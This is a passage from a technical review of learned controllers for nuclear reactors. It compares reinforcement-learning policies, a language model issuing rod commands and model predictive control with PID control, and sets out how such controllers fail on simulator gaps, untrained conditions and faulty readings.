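where p is the resulting power and p* the requested power, both in percent of full power. An error of half a point earns 1.5, and an error of three points costs 1. An episode, meaning one complete trial, ends early if the error exceeds 5 points, if power exceeds 110%, or if the drums reach either end of their travel. An early end forfeits all the remaining rewards. The policy therefore has to follow the request roughly before it can gain much by reducing the error further.

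Every training episode used the same 200-second power request, which fell from 100% to 55% of full power and then rose to 80%. The requested power changed by an average of at least 21 percentage points a minute, about four times the rate that automatic rod control can follow in the Westinghouse plants.

### Proximal policy optimization

Tunkle and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the two algorithms that recur in this field. During training, the network outputs a probability distribution over drum speeds, and the program draws a speed from it at random, so the policy tries different actions in similar states.

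A second output, the critic, estimates how much reward should follow from each state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, its advantage A is positive and training makes that action more likely. If it leads to less, training makes it less likely. Let q be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then maximises the average of

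min( qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds q between the two limits and ε is usually 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the policy gains nothing from making it more likely still in the same update. This keeps one lucky batch of trials from rewriting the whole policy. After training, the random draw stops and the policy always returns the same action for the same inputs.

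Ten copies of the simulator ran in parallel for a total of 2 million simulated seconds. The best policy appeared after 1.2 million seconds, equivalent to about 14 days of reactor operation. Performance then got worse, so the researchers kept the earlier policy.

For comparison, the researchers tuned a PID controller on the same 200-second request. Two optimisation methods gave the same best gains: 0.078 for the proportional term, 0.3 for the derivative term and zero for the integral term.

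### Short ramps and long runs

The tests used three new requests. The first had sharper ramps than the training request, the second went down to 30% power, and the third lasted 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points of full power.

| Controller | Sharp ramps, 200 s | Down to 30%, 200 s | Long run, 20,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
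| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| One policy, same command to all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| One policy, eight separate commands | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven commands | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Eight copies of one policy, one per drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

In both short tests, the policy that moved all drums together had less than half the error of the PID controller. The policy turned the drums about as far in total, 92.1 degrees against 91.9 in the first test. Most of its advantage came when the requested power abruptly changed direction or slope. At one such change, near 35% power, the PID controller was off by more than 2 percentage points. Tunkle and colleagues concede that these changes would probably be smoother in real load following.

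They suggest that the policy did better at low power because it received the drum angle, which determines how much each degree of rotation changes reactivity. An engineer could give a PID controller the same information by varying its gains with the angle. The comparison didn't include such a controller, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much came from the extra measurement.

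On the long run, the average error was equivalent to 1.4 kilowatts for the PID controller and 57 kilowatts for the policy. Both controllers command a drum speed, so under PID the drums keep turning as long as any power error remains. The drum angle therefore integrates the error, much as the water level does in a CANDU liquid zone. This is how the PID controller kept its average error small without an integral term.

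A learned policy does not have to behave that way. It can return a speed of zero while the power is a quarter of a point off, and during training that error would have reduced the reward by only 0.26 out of a possible 2 each second. Xenon barely changes in 200 seconds, so training had never exposed the policy to the slow drift in the long test. Tunkle and colleagues infer that the policy does not directly minimise the error, which they say raises an explainability problem.

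The researchers kept long runs out of the training to see whether a policy trained on short runs would also work on long ones. It did, but with a persistent error. They still consider the result acceptable, because the policy's error stayed within 1% of full power and the PID controller had the largest momentary error in the long run. Training on long runs might remove the persistent error, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

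### Controlling eight drums separately

Tunkle and colleagues also trained a single policy to issue eight separate drum commands at once, because separate commands could correct the uneven power that can develop in a real core. This policy had the smallest error of any controller in the short tests, but it turned the drums two and a half times as far as the PID controller did because it often turned some drums inward while turning others outward.

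Such movements cancel in point kinetics, but in a real core they would raise power on one side and lower it on the other. Over the long run, most of the drums reached the ends of their travel, leaving few to control the reactor, and the average error rose to 2.22 points.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the gap between the fastest and slowest drum commands, but the policy still moved the drums unevenly. When they increased the penalty, training tended to produce a policy that hardly moved the drums at all, which kept them symmetrical but made the policy useless for control. During the long run, the policy trained with the original penalty failed early. It lasted about 26 minutes, judging by its total error divided by its average error.

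The third arrangement, multi-agent reinforcement learning, treats each drum as a separate agent. All eight agents use the same policy, and each receives the angle of its own drum. Drums that start at the same angle get identical commands, so the policy doesn't have to learn symmetry. Each simulated second also supplies eight training examples. The best version needed about 1.5 million simulated seconds of training, compared with 2.8 million for the single policy with eight commands.

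This arrangement performed about as well as PID on the sharp ramps and somewhat better at low power. It was the most accurate learned controller on the long run, though its error was 30 times that of PID. When the researchers froze one drum in place, the other seven moved together to compensate. In a real core, the drums nearest the frozen one would have to compensate more than the others, which a model without geometry can't represent.

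### Noisy power readings

The last set of tests added random errors to the measured power, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, or 1.1 megawatts. The researchers ran the test 50 times at each noise level. As the noise increased, the single-command policy and the multi-agent version both accumulated less error and moved the drums less than PID did.

The PID controller's gains probably explain part of this. With a derivative gain of 0.3, a jump of one point between successive readings adds 0.3 degrees a second to the command, more than half the permitted speed. The researchers tuned those gains on clean readings and didn't filter the signal. Practical controllers usually filter it, as Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows that the policy tolerates noise better than an unfiltered PID controller with a strong derivative term.

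### Diluting boron during start-up

Starting up a pressurized-water reactor takes hours, including a long period in which operators gradually dilute the boron in the coolant. In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, Lee and Kim automated the whole sequence on an IAEA-distributed training simulator of a small pressurized-water reactor. They divided the procedure into tasks, then used if-then rules for steps with a clear trigger, such as withdrawing a group of rods or connecting the generator, and a learned policy only for the boron dilution.

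At each decision, the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as lowering the boron concentration by 5, 2 or 1 parts per million or leaving it unchanged. Its inputs are the recent histories of reactor power, boron concentration, total reactivity and the rate of power increase. The program turns these histories into coloured images for an image-processing network. PPO training took about 1,400 episodes on an ordinary desktop computer, and the policy had more or less settled by episode 1,000.

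In the full demonstration, the rule-based controller withdrew the rods in the first 20 minutes. The learned policy then spent almost five hours diluting boron to bring the reactor to 8% power, and the rule-based controller raised it from there to 100%. The whole start-up took 7 hours and 43 minutes, and power never grew faster than the limit of 0.5 decades (factors of ten) per minute. The policy was in control for more than 60% of the time, but only over the lowest 8% of the power range.

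Lee and Kim also compared three ways to control the dilution. A single written rule, which diluted whenever reactivity fell below 0.001, reached 8% power after 9,809 seconds and then overshot. An ordinary PPO policy that used current readings instead of images took 12,161 seconds and oscillated. The image-based policy took 12,837 seconds and was the only one to settle, within a ±1% band around the target. By the paper's measure, its remaining deviation was 27 times smaller than the rule's.

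The difference between the two PPO policies suggests that the recent history mattered more than the training algorithm. The comparison with the written rule is weaker, because Lee and Kim deliberately limited that baseline to one rule and say that a stable approach would need more. Operators already slow the dilution as they near the target, and a few extra rules could do the same.

They also fed a periodically stuck reactivity signal to the image-based policy and to the single rule. The rule acts directly on that signal, and its boron concentration and power departed visibly from the normal run. The policy still reached the normal run's pattern, a little late. This is one of the few tests of a faulty instrument in this literature, but it covered only one kind of fault in one signal, and the other three inputs remained correct.

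### Controlling the pressurizer level

The closest work to coolant control concerns the pressurizer. In *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, Seoung and Lee (2026) used a Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute simulator to train a policy to bring the water level to 50% from near 70% or 30%. The policy adjusted two valves controlling the coolant supply every 12 seconds. A separate controller operated the spray and held the pressure between 22 and 28 bar. This is far below normal operating pressure, so the task is part of heating up or cooling down the plant.

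The training algorithm was soft actor-critic, the other common choice. PPO discards its trial data after each update, but soft actor-critic stores past trials and learns from them repeatedly. It maximises the expected value of

Σ [ r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are in state s_t, and α sets the weight of that variety. The extra term keeps the policy from settling on one action before it has tried the alternatives.

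The reward gave 10 points whenever the level was within one percentage point of the target. It subtracted an amount proportional to the square of the error and a further amount if the level fell below the target. To speed up learning, Seoung and Lee added a shaping term, proportional to

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a value to each water level, s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. The policy receives an immediate reward for moving towards a higher-valued level. If γ is close to 1, the terms for the intermediate levels almost cancel over an episode, so the policy can't collect reward by moving back and forth. In theory, the best policy for the original task is therefore still the best. Designing Φ by hand takes expertise and repeated trials, so a second learning program chose the shape of Φ and revised it every ten episodes.

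The researchers ran eight experiments of about 10,000 episodes each, varying the weights on accuracy and undershoot. For the falling level, a weight of 10 on undershoot gave the best results on both measures, cutting the mean squared error from 303.5 to 266.8 and the undershoot score from 1.414 to 0.011. For the rising level, increasing the weight on undershoot raised the error from 50.7 with no weight to 94.1 with the heaviest. The undershoot score improved from 4.056 to 2.904 over the first three settings. The score of 1.432 for the fourth setting isn't comparable because it measures overshoot.

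These numbers come from the last 200 training episodes, when some of the policy's actions were still random. A level that starts 20 points from the target has a squared error of 400, so an average of 267 suggests that the level was far from 50% for much of the measured time. The results table has no entry for a PID controller or a policy trained without shaping, so it can't show that the learning or the shaping improved on a simpler method.

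Seoung and Lee suggest that the second program learned to place the peak of Φ slightly off target, which would make the policy slow down in time. The final shapes only weakly support this. In each direction, two of the four peaks lay above 50% and two below.

The policy's inputs were the level, the target, the difference between them, and the positions of the two valves. They did not include pressure or temperature elsewhere in the circuit. Those measurements could have revealed the boiling outside the pressurizer at Three Mile Island, so this policy would have had no way to recognise it.

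Tunkle and colleagues mention an earlier study, also on a simulator from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, in which a policy controlled more of the plant. The policy, trained with soft actor-critic, operated four valves and a heater together while a pressurized-water reactor warmed up, and it met the study's control targets and safety requirements.

### A sodium-cooled microreactor

VSLLIM is a University of New Mexico design for a microreactor that produces 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. Liquid sodium circulates through its core without pumps because hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks, so more power drives more coolant through the core. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) used soft actor-critic to train policies that move two groups of control rods during start-up. An ordinary proportional-integral loop controlled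 the flow of a second sodium circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor, so the policies affected the coolant only through the reactor's power.

The report calls its simulator a digital twin, which usually means a model updated with measurements from a particular plant. VSLLIM exists only as a design, so there is no plant to measure. The simulator uses point kinetics for the core and separate heat and flow equations for the sodium.

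The policy had to reproduce a start-up from 0.5 to 10 megawatts that a conventional controller had already performed. The conventional controller uses proportional and derivative terms, and has a rule that limits reactivity so that power rises gradually. The policy has no such rule, but the program around it limits rod speed to 0.125 millimetres a second.

The group had previously tried supervised learning, in which a network learns from recorded examples without operating the plant. Those networks predicted rod positions very accurately on recorded data but performed poorly when given control. One levelled off at 6.37 megawatts instead of 10, and others raised the power too quickly. A small error in rod position changes the power, so the network receives inputs unlike any in its recordings and has not learned how to recover. Reinforcement learning exposes the policy to the results of its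 own errors during training.

Training was still unreliable. The first five of the 25 runs were for troubleshooting. Only six runs produced any policy that completed the start-up, with 13 such policies in total. All the successful networks had 64 or 256 units in each layer, and none of those with 16 or 32 succeeded.

The researchers then placed the successful policies in a software version of an industrial controller, which read the simulated plant every 50 milliseconds. The report gives final powers for three policies, which reached 9.8, 9.93 and 10.02 megawatts against a target of 10. Another policy, tested on lower targets it had not trained on, finished 2.8% too high at 7.5 megawatts and 2.5% too high at 5, but within 0.1% at 2. The simulated sensors had no noise. Since the conventional controller supplied the example to copy, these results show that a policy can come close to an existing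 controller, but not that it can improve on it.

In October 2025, two graduate students at Purdue University in Indiana used an encrypted connection to start up the simulated reactor in New Mexico. They gave the commands for each stage, and the learned policy moved the rods during the final stage.

### A language model that issues rod commands

A more unusual approach uses a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) started from a small language model with 360 million parameters. They wrote each control problem as a line of numbers giving the starting power, the requested power, and a position, time and speed for each of two groups of control rods. The model receives the two powers and completes the line with the rod values.

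In the first stage of training, the model learned what valid rod commands look like without seeing any powers. In the second, it learned which commands go with which power change. Without the first stage, only 0.3% of the commands worked. The researchers generated the examples with KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurized-water reactor, and tested each version of the model on 2,000 new cases.

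With 1,000 training examples, 36.9% of the commands brought the final power to within 5% of the target. The share rose to 83.9% with 10,000 examples and 97.4% with 100,000. With the largest training set, 92.0% of the 2,000 runs ended within 1% of the target, and all of them ended within 10%. The paper also gives a worst error of under 2%, which can't be right if 53 of those runs missed by more than 5%.

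Lee and colleagues call this "closed-loop" control, but they mean that a simulator checks the result. The model issues a single command at the start, and KOMODO calculates the whole power change with no correction to the rods along the way. The controllers in the comparison had the same restriction. The one labelled PID multiplied the requested change by a fixed gain to get a rod movement, and it succeeded in 40.7% of cases. A version with six gains for different sizes of change succeeded in 75.8%. Neither used the feedback that makes a PID controller effective, and Lee and colleagues state that their baseline does not represent good classical practice.

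The model succeeded in every case where the power had to change by 10% or more, but in only 86% of cases with smaller changes. A command that misses a small change by more than 5% of the target is a poor result, but an ordinary feedback loop would detect the error within seconds and keep moving the rods.

The model also issued mostly simple commands. In 76% of the tests it moved only the second group of rods, although such commands made up 30% of its training examples. Lee and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model had learned the most reliable strategy, but they note that every case began with the rods in the same positions, which may have favoured that group. They describe the model as a possible component of a larger safety architecture and say that the work does not address faulty sensors or abnormal conditions.

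### The test on a real reactor

PUR-1 is a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. Idaho National Laboratory's press release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 13, 2026) describes a test on the reactor by teams from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois. The controller moved an auxiliary control rod to reduce small fluctuations in power. Nobody at the site moved the rods by hand during these adjustments, and the reactor's safety systems kept full authority throughout.

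The test linked PUR-1, a working reactor in Indiana, with high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia that was connected to the reactor's digital twin. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic digital control loop. They then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The laboratory says this was the first use of such a geographically distributed system to adjust a research reactor's power in real time.

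The demonstration shows that a learned controller's output can pass through a long chain of computers and move a real rod, but it provides little evidence of how well the controller performed. The release omits the training algorithm, the reactor's power during the test, the reactivity that the auxiliary rod could add, and how long the learned controller was in control. It also omits figures for the fluctuations before and after, any comparison with the automatic loop that preceded the learned controller, and what would have happened to the rod if the connection had failed.

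A low-power reactor is also easier to control in some respects, because its fuel barely warms and little xenon forms. The slow changes that caused the learned policy's persistent error in the Holos-Quad simulation therefore hardly occur. Learned controllers have already been used on larger machinery outside the nuclear industry. Tunkle and colleagues cite one that learned from past operating data and then improved combustion at four coal-fired power stations.

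### Conditions outside the tests

Simulated tests of the Holos-Quad and VSLLIM controllers used point kinetics, so they could not include the side-to-side power swings that xenon causes, or a power split between the top and bottom of the core like the one at Chernobyl. Tunkle and colleagues expect controllers to still be trained on simple models and then checked on detailed ones.

They also excluded accidents in which the reactor becomes prompt critical, since separate emergency rods are meant to handle those. In such an accident, power would rise more slowly in the Holos-Quad model than in the earlier light-water example, because its neutron generations last 0.00168 seconds, 84 times longer. At a reactivity of 0.001 above β, the Holos-Quad's power would initially grow by a factor of e every 1.7 seconds. Without feedback, the light-water core's power would do so every 0.02 seconds, or 50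 times between two actions of a controller that acts once a second.

The sensor tests covered random noise and one stuck signal, but not a steady bias, such as the false high level that a hot reference column produces in a steam generator. Tunkle and colleagues list biased measurements among the topics for future work. Their policy also relies on readings exactly one second apart and on drums that all move at the same instant, neither of which a real plant can guarantee.

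The studies all compared learned controllers with weak conventional ones. Tunkle and colleagues expect that model predictive control, which uses a plant model to calculate the best sequence of actions over a coming period, would outperform their PID controller, but they consider it too slow for detailed models of the whole core.

Coolant control was tested the least. The only coolant equipment that learned policies controlled in these performance tests were the two supply valves in Seoung and Lee's study and the valves in the earlier heat-up study. No policy controlled steam-generator feedwater, boiling-water reactor recirculation pumps or emergency injection, and none had to respond to a leak.

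## What would a plant gain, and does the gain require learning?

Supporters of learned control expect it to reduce staffing needs, smooth power changes, reduce wear and prevent mistakes. Most of these gains would come from any kind of automation, and French reactors already follow demand using conventional control. The case for learning is stronger when it supplements conventional control loops during unusually fast power changes, but the evidence for this still comes from simulations.

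### Staff and control rooms

*Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) gives preliminary results from a survey of advanced-reactor stakeholders. Respondents ranked lower operating and maintenance costs as the biggest benefit of automated or autonomous operation, with safety and plant efficiency tied for second.

Staff costs per megawatt-hour are highest in small reactors. EDF's *Etude sur la modulation* (2026) estimates that one extra person per reactor would cost about €5 million a year across the company's 57 French reactors, or about €88,000 a person. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people working 35 hours a week, which costs about €440,000 a year. At full power, that post adds about 4 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1,300-megawatt reactor, and about €10 if the reactor is a microreactor that generates 5 megawatts of electricity.

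Idaho National Laboratory proposes replacing many small on-site control rooms with one remote centre. If one post supervised ten of these microreactors, the cost of that post would fall to about €1 per megawatt-hour. The laboratory's microreactor cost model (2026) takes the number of reactors each operator monitors as an input, so it can calculate what such staffing would save, but not whether a controller is good enough to allow it.

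Larger units can share operators too. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) cites NuScale's staffing of one operator for every three modules and one senior operator for twelve, or five people for a twelve-module plant. It links such reductions to human-factors engineering, risk analysis and training. None of these sources estimates how many more posts a learned controller would cut than conventional automation would.

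The people Agarwal surveyed also doubted that learning was essential. At most 34% said that autonomous control requires artificial intelligence. Of six challenges, they ranked the regulatory path as the biggest and the technical limits of software as the smallest. Judging from the percentages, probably only about 38 people answered.

### How French reactors follow demand

Nuclear plants generate about 70% of France's electricity, so they can't all run at full power when demand is low. EDF has varied their output since the 1980s, and the designers added extra control rods to allow this. Most French reactors can go from full power to 20% in about 30 minutes. They usually change output by roughly 3% of full power a minute, which is 30 megawatts for the 900-megawatt units and 40 for larger ones. All the regulating systems can stay in automatic mode down to 20% power. Each unit must be able to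 make two deep reductions a day.

EDF defines modulation as running a reactor below its available power, or shutting it down, for reasons such as low demand or saving fuel. According to EDF, the output lost to modulation rose from 15 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 33 in 2025, mainly because wind and solar generation grew while demand stagnated. An older EDF presentation, *For a low carbon electricity generation*, put the lost output at 16 terawatt-hours, about 4% of available output. Much of the recent increase came in periods when the market price was below the cost of running the reactor. Reducing power in those periods avoids losing money, but a more accurate controller would not create demand for the unused electricity.

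The limits on load following are mostly physical. Fuel can stay at reduced power with rods inserted for only a limited time, because the fuel under the rods burns less and can become a hot spot when they come out. Late in a fuel cycle, the coolant contains little boron, so diluting it further is slow and produces a lot of waste water. Some tests require three or four days of steady power every month. Faults in the systems that treat liquid waste from the reactor circuit can reduce the fleet's flexibility by up to 56 reactor-weeks a year.

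A better controller could ease some of these limits. Power changes account for about 20% of one main category of liquid waste, and a controller that coordinated rods and boron well might reduce that share. EDF does not estimate the size of the possible reduction.

### Planning ahead for xenon

Managing xenon leaves more room for improvement. French operators use rods and boron to keep power balanced between the top and bottom of the core, which prevents xenon oscillations. In the 900-megawatt units, two deep power reductions close together can force a crew to pause at intermediate power before returning to full power. The grid operator may give only 20 minutes' notice of a change, and a delay changes how much xenon the crew must handle.

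At its Cattenom plant, EDF is testing a tool that simulates a power change before the operators carry it out. EDF expects the tool to cost €4 million to develop and deploy. It helps the operators anticipate xenon, but they still handle the controls.

Model predictive control automates this kind of planning. It uses an explicit model of the plant,

x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)

where x_k lists quantities such as power, temperature and xenon at step k, and u_k is the control action. At every step, an optimizer looks for the sequence of actions over the next N steps that minimises

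Σ [ (p_k − p*_k)² + w(u_k − u_(k−1))² ]

while keeping power, temperature and rod speed within set limits. Here p is the predicted power, p* is the requested power, and the weight w discourages abrupt changes in the action. The controller carries out only the first action, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. If the model includes xenon and looks several hours ahead, the controller can prepare for a build-up before it affects power.

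This method needs a good model and enough computing time at each step. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) argues that reinforcement learning reduces the need for a precise model because it learns by trial and error. For a reactor, however, the trials take place in a simulator, which is itself a model. The speed advantage is clearer, because most of the computation is done during training.

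Agarwal compared PID with two versions of model predictive control in a simulation of PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor. One version predicted the reactor's behaviour with short equations fitted to data, and the other used a neural network. The table gives the mean squared tracking error in millionths, followed by the number of control actions.

| Seconds between actions | PID | Predictive, fitted equations | Predictive, neural network |
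|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33; 177 actions | 108; 18 actions | 612; 565 actions |
| 5 | 52; 110 actions | 120; 36 actions | 2,090,680; 54 actions |
| 10 | 480; 45 actions | 144; 30 actions | 1,281; 244 actions |
| 20 | 976; 24 actions | 637; 17 actions | 948; 132 actions |

PID was more accurate when it could act every one or five seconds, and the version with fitted equations was more accurate at longer intervals. The fitted-equation version took fewer actions than PID at every interval. The neural-network version had an enormous error at five seconds, which the presentation doesn't explain.

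Both predictive versions in this comparison learned a model from data, but an optimizer with a written objective chose the actions. Learning can therefore improve a controller's predictions without replacing its decision rule. The comparison did not include a reinforcement-learning policy.

### Changing the gains with power

A simpler remedy is gain scheduling, in which a PID controller uses different gains at different power levels. The CANDU program already does this when it reduces K_level at low power.

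Learning can help choose a controller's gains. In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park, of the Korean company GNP System, simulated a small reactor that produces 160 megawatts of heat. Park condensed a learned policy into 18 gains, six for each of three power ranges. The resulting controller runs without a neural network, and an engineer can inspect every gain.

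The tests included sensor noise and errors of 5 to 15% in four of the plant model's parameters. When the requested power fell from 100% to 50% and rose again at 5% a minute, a controller with one fixed set of gains had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.59 percentage points. The learned gain schedule reduced this to 0.89. A combined controller, with stronger PID control of the rods, learned control of other equipment and a safety filter, reduced it to 0.40. Park did not test a schedule tuned by an engineer, so the result doesn't show that finding the gains required learning.

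When the requested power jumped by 20 points, the combined controller's total error was 76% lower than with fixed gains, but its largest error rose from 16.2 to 40.4 points. Its typical error over 3,000 seconds was 1.54 points, so it can't have been more than 20 points off for longer than about 18 seconds in total. At Park's own limit of 5% a minute, going from 20 points off to 40 would take four minutes. The power must therefore have broken that limit, although the paper reports no safety violations. The margin against overheating the fuel stayed above its minimum.

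### Wear, noise and start-up

EDF calculates that a 10% increase in routine maintenance caused by modulation would cost the French fleet €280 million a year. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation does not show how much better control could save.

Much of the wear comes from the power changes themselves. Turbines and generators heat and cool as output varies, and stopping and restarting them causes further fatigue. A learned controller that followed the same power schedule would leave most of this wear unchanged. It might reduce rod movement, but in the most heavily used rod drives of the 1,300-megawatt units, only about 10% of the wear comes from load following, and most comes from the constant small adjustments that regulate grid frequency. A conventional controller can also reduce rod movement by ignoring errors below a chosen size.

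Reducing wear can make a plant less safe. At low power, EDF can protect its feedwater pumps by running one without keeping the other ready as a backup, but this slightly raises the risk of a reactor trip. A reward for saving equipment would have to account for that risk.

The evidence on noisy sensors is no stronger, because Tunkle and colleagues compared their policy with a PID controller that had no filter. Lee and Kim's simulated start-up shows that automation can take over hours of repetitive manual work, but written rules handled most of the individual steps. Neither study measured how many human errors a learned controller would prevent.

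### Adding learning to existing loops

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025), a study listed by Idaho National Laboratory, keeps the PID loop and adds a learned signal to its output:

u = u_PID + u_learned

The learned part is a feedforward signal, which acts on an expected disturbance before the error has fully developed. It was meant to keep the temperature at the steam generator's outlet steady while power changed by 9 to 15% a minute, roughly three to five times the usual French rate. A policy trained with PPO gave the best combination of accurate tracking and steadiness, and took about a millisecond per decision.

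The study also tested two failures of the learned part. The controller performed well when the added signal disappeared and less well when the signal stuck at one value, but in both cases the PID loop kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. An integral term can offset a stuck signal by building up an equal and opposite output, as long as the equipment has enough travel left. It would be less effective against a signal that kept changing in the wrong direction.

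*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof et al., 2025) applies learning one level above the control loops. In its simulated salt-cooled reactor, which produces 280 megawatts of heat, one PID loop moves the control rods and two others adjust the coolant pumps to hold temperatures steady. Once a month, a learned policy sets hourly power targets for the month ahead and decides whether to shut the plant for pump maintenance. It balances grid demand against pump wear, which is faster when power changes.

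A separate program called a reference governor checks each target before it reaches the PID loops. It predicts the plant's response with a fast approximate model and changes the target if the predicted pump flow or temperature crosses a limit. In one demonstration, the model's temperature prediction was slightly too low, and the simulated plant exceeded its 617°C limit despite the governor's correction.

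In a one-year simulation, the policy scheduled maintenance for two worn pumps after the first month. Lim and colleagues do not report how much money this saved compared with a fixed schedule. A conventional optimizer could also plan power and maintenance, so the study shows that learning can do this job but doesn't show that it is necessary.

These two arrangements probably offer most of the plausible benefit at lower risk than direct learned control. The learned component can anticipate a disturbance or plan around wear, while a conventional control loop moves the rods and valves. The risk is lower only if engineers limit the size of the added signal or the range of targets. Neither study compares its arrangement with direct learned control of the same equipment, so how much of the benefit each keeps is a matter of judgement.

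### Could it make a plant safer?

A good controller could correct a drift before the plant reached a trip limit. It could also monitor many measurements at once, continuously, and take over repetitive steps in which operators make slips. Fewer trips would mean fewer sudden temperature changes and fewer demands on the shutdown equipment. Conventional automation can provide many of these safety benefits too. With either kind of automation, operators might get less practice, and EDF says that frequent power changes help its operators keep their skills.

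Confirming a benefit would take operating records from similar plants, some with learned controllers and some with well-tuned conventional ones. The records would have to show trips, manual takeovers, operator errors and the smallest margins to safety limits. Fewer trips alone would not show a benefit, because a controller could avoid trips by holding the plant just short of a limit for longer.

Trips are also so rare that the comparison would take a long time. If a conventional plant trips once every two years on average, twenty reactor-years of operation would produce about ten trips. Plants with learned controllers might have half as many over the same operating time, but five or fewer trips would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the controllers made no difference.

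## How could a learned controller fail?

A learned controller can fail in the same ways as ordinary plant software, and training adds several more. For most of the added failures, researchers understand how they happen better than how often. Researchers have simulated only a few faults.

### A simulator that differs from the plant

A policy learns how a simulated reactor responds. If the real plant responds differently, the policy can do exactly what it learned and still choose a wrong action. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that their point kinetics model leaves out spatial detail to run faster, so it can't represent power tilting towards one side of the core.

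Suppose the two halves of a core normally supply 50% of the power each, and xenon shifts the split to 60% and 40% without changing the total. The Holos-Quad reward is 2 minus the error in total power, so the policy would still receive the maximum reward while one half of the core ran 20% above its normal power. Its inputs (total power, target power and drum angle) would not change either. A PID controller that received only total power would also not detect the shift.

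Training can make such a gap worse, because a policy can earn reward from actions that work only in the simulator. The Holos-Quad policy that turned some drums inward and others outward may be an example, because nothing in the simulator discouraged such movements.

Differences in timing matter as well. As an illustration, let e_t be the power error at second t, and suppose that a policy removes a fraction k of the error every second:

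e_(t+1) = e_t − k e_t

The policy earns the most reward with k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. Now suppose that the real drum motors respond one second later than the simulated ones:

e_(t+1) = e_t − k e_(t−1)

With k = 1, an error of one point follows the sequence 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and keeps oscillating indefinitely. With k = 0.25, the error fades away without oscillating. Engineers who tune a conventional loop usually leave some margin for delays like this. Training does not push a policy to leave that margin if the simulator has no delays and the reward counts only the error.

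A more detailed simulator helps, but it may be too slow for training. Tunkle and colleagues cite a study of drum positions over years of fuel use, in which researchers replaced the detailed simulation with a neural network fitted to thousands of its results. A policy trained on such a network can pick up errors from both the network and the original simulation.

The usual check on a trained network may not reveal mistakes in the simulator that produced its training data. Developers set aside some data and confirm that the network's errors on it are similar to its errors in training, as Nuclear Engineering International describes in its account of a Southwest Research Institute study for the NRC. If the same simulator produced all the data, the test set contains the same mistakes as the training set.

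Lee and colleagues also tested their rod-command model on a second simulator, PyRK, where more than 94% of its commands succeeded. However, they adapted the model to each simulator. The result shows that the training method can be used with another simulator, but not that a finished controller would work in a plant that differed from its simulator.

### Conditions outside the training

A neural network returns an action for any list of numbers, including combinations that never occurred in training, and its output looks the same whether or not the input resembles the training data.

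Training often leaves out the conditions in which a good action matters most. Tunkle and colleagues ended an episode when the power error passed 5 percentage points. Seoung and Lee ended theirs when the pressurizer level fell below 17% or rose above 99%, or when pressure and temperature left their permitted range. Ending episodes early speeds up learning, but it gives the policy no training in recovering from a large error. In a plant, a pump failure or a sudden loss of electrical load could cause such an error within seconds.

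A stuck valve is a simpler case. Seoung and Lee's policy receives the positions of its two valves but not its previous commands. If one valve jams half open, the policy can't distinguish it from a valve it hasn't yet commanded to move. It might repeat the same closing command every 12 seconds while the level keeps rising. It might also compensate with the other valve, but Seoung and Lee report no test of this.

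In the only Holos-Quad experiment that tested stuck equipment, the seven working drums compensated for the frozen one, which is encouraging. But testing one fault at a time covers only a small part of the possibilities. If each of the 14 zone valves in a CANDU reactor can be working, stuck open or stuck closed, there are 3^14, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Most are extremely unlikely, but each could occur at different power levels and with different amounts of xenon.

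Lee and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry can't use a controller that has to learn on the plant before it becomes safe, and that it can't simulate every unusual case beforehand. They propose training on very large sets of simulated examples. This helps with variations that the simulator can produce, but adding examples won't cover a fault that nobody included in the simulations.

A reactor's behaviour changes as its fuel ages, even when nothing is faulty. Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel and releases fewer delayed neutrons than uranium does when it splits, so β in a light-water reactor falls from about 0.0065 with fresh fuel to roughly 0.005 late in a fuel cycle. The table gives point kinetics results for two control errors, with the other values unchanged and no feedback.

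| Reactivity added | Time for power to grow by a factor of e, β = 0.0065 | The same, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 0.0055 | 2.3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

With the older fuel, the smaller error remains manageable, but the larger one makes the reactor prompt critical. Such changes in the fuel could matter more in the Holos-Quad, because its designers intend it to run for 3 to 20 years without refuelling. Tunkle and colleagues used one fixed set of reactor values, so their tests don't show how well a policy would perform as the fuel aged.

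### False and missing readings

A policy normally acts on each input as if it were correct. But instruments can freeze, drift or stop sending data, and even then the software has to pass the policy some number.

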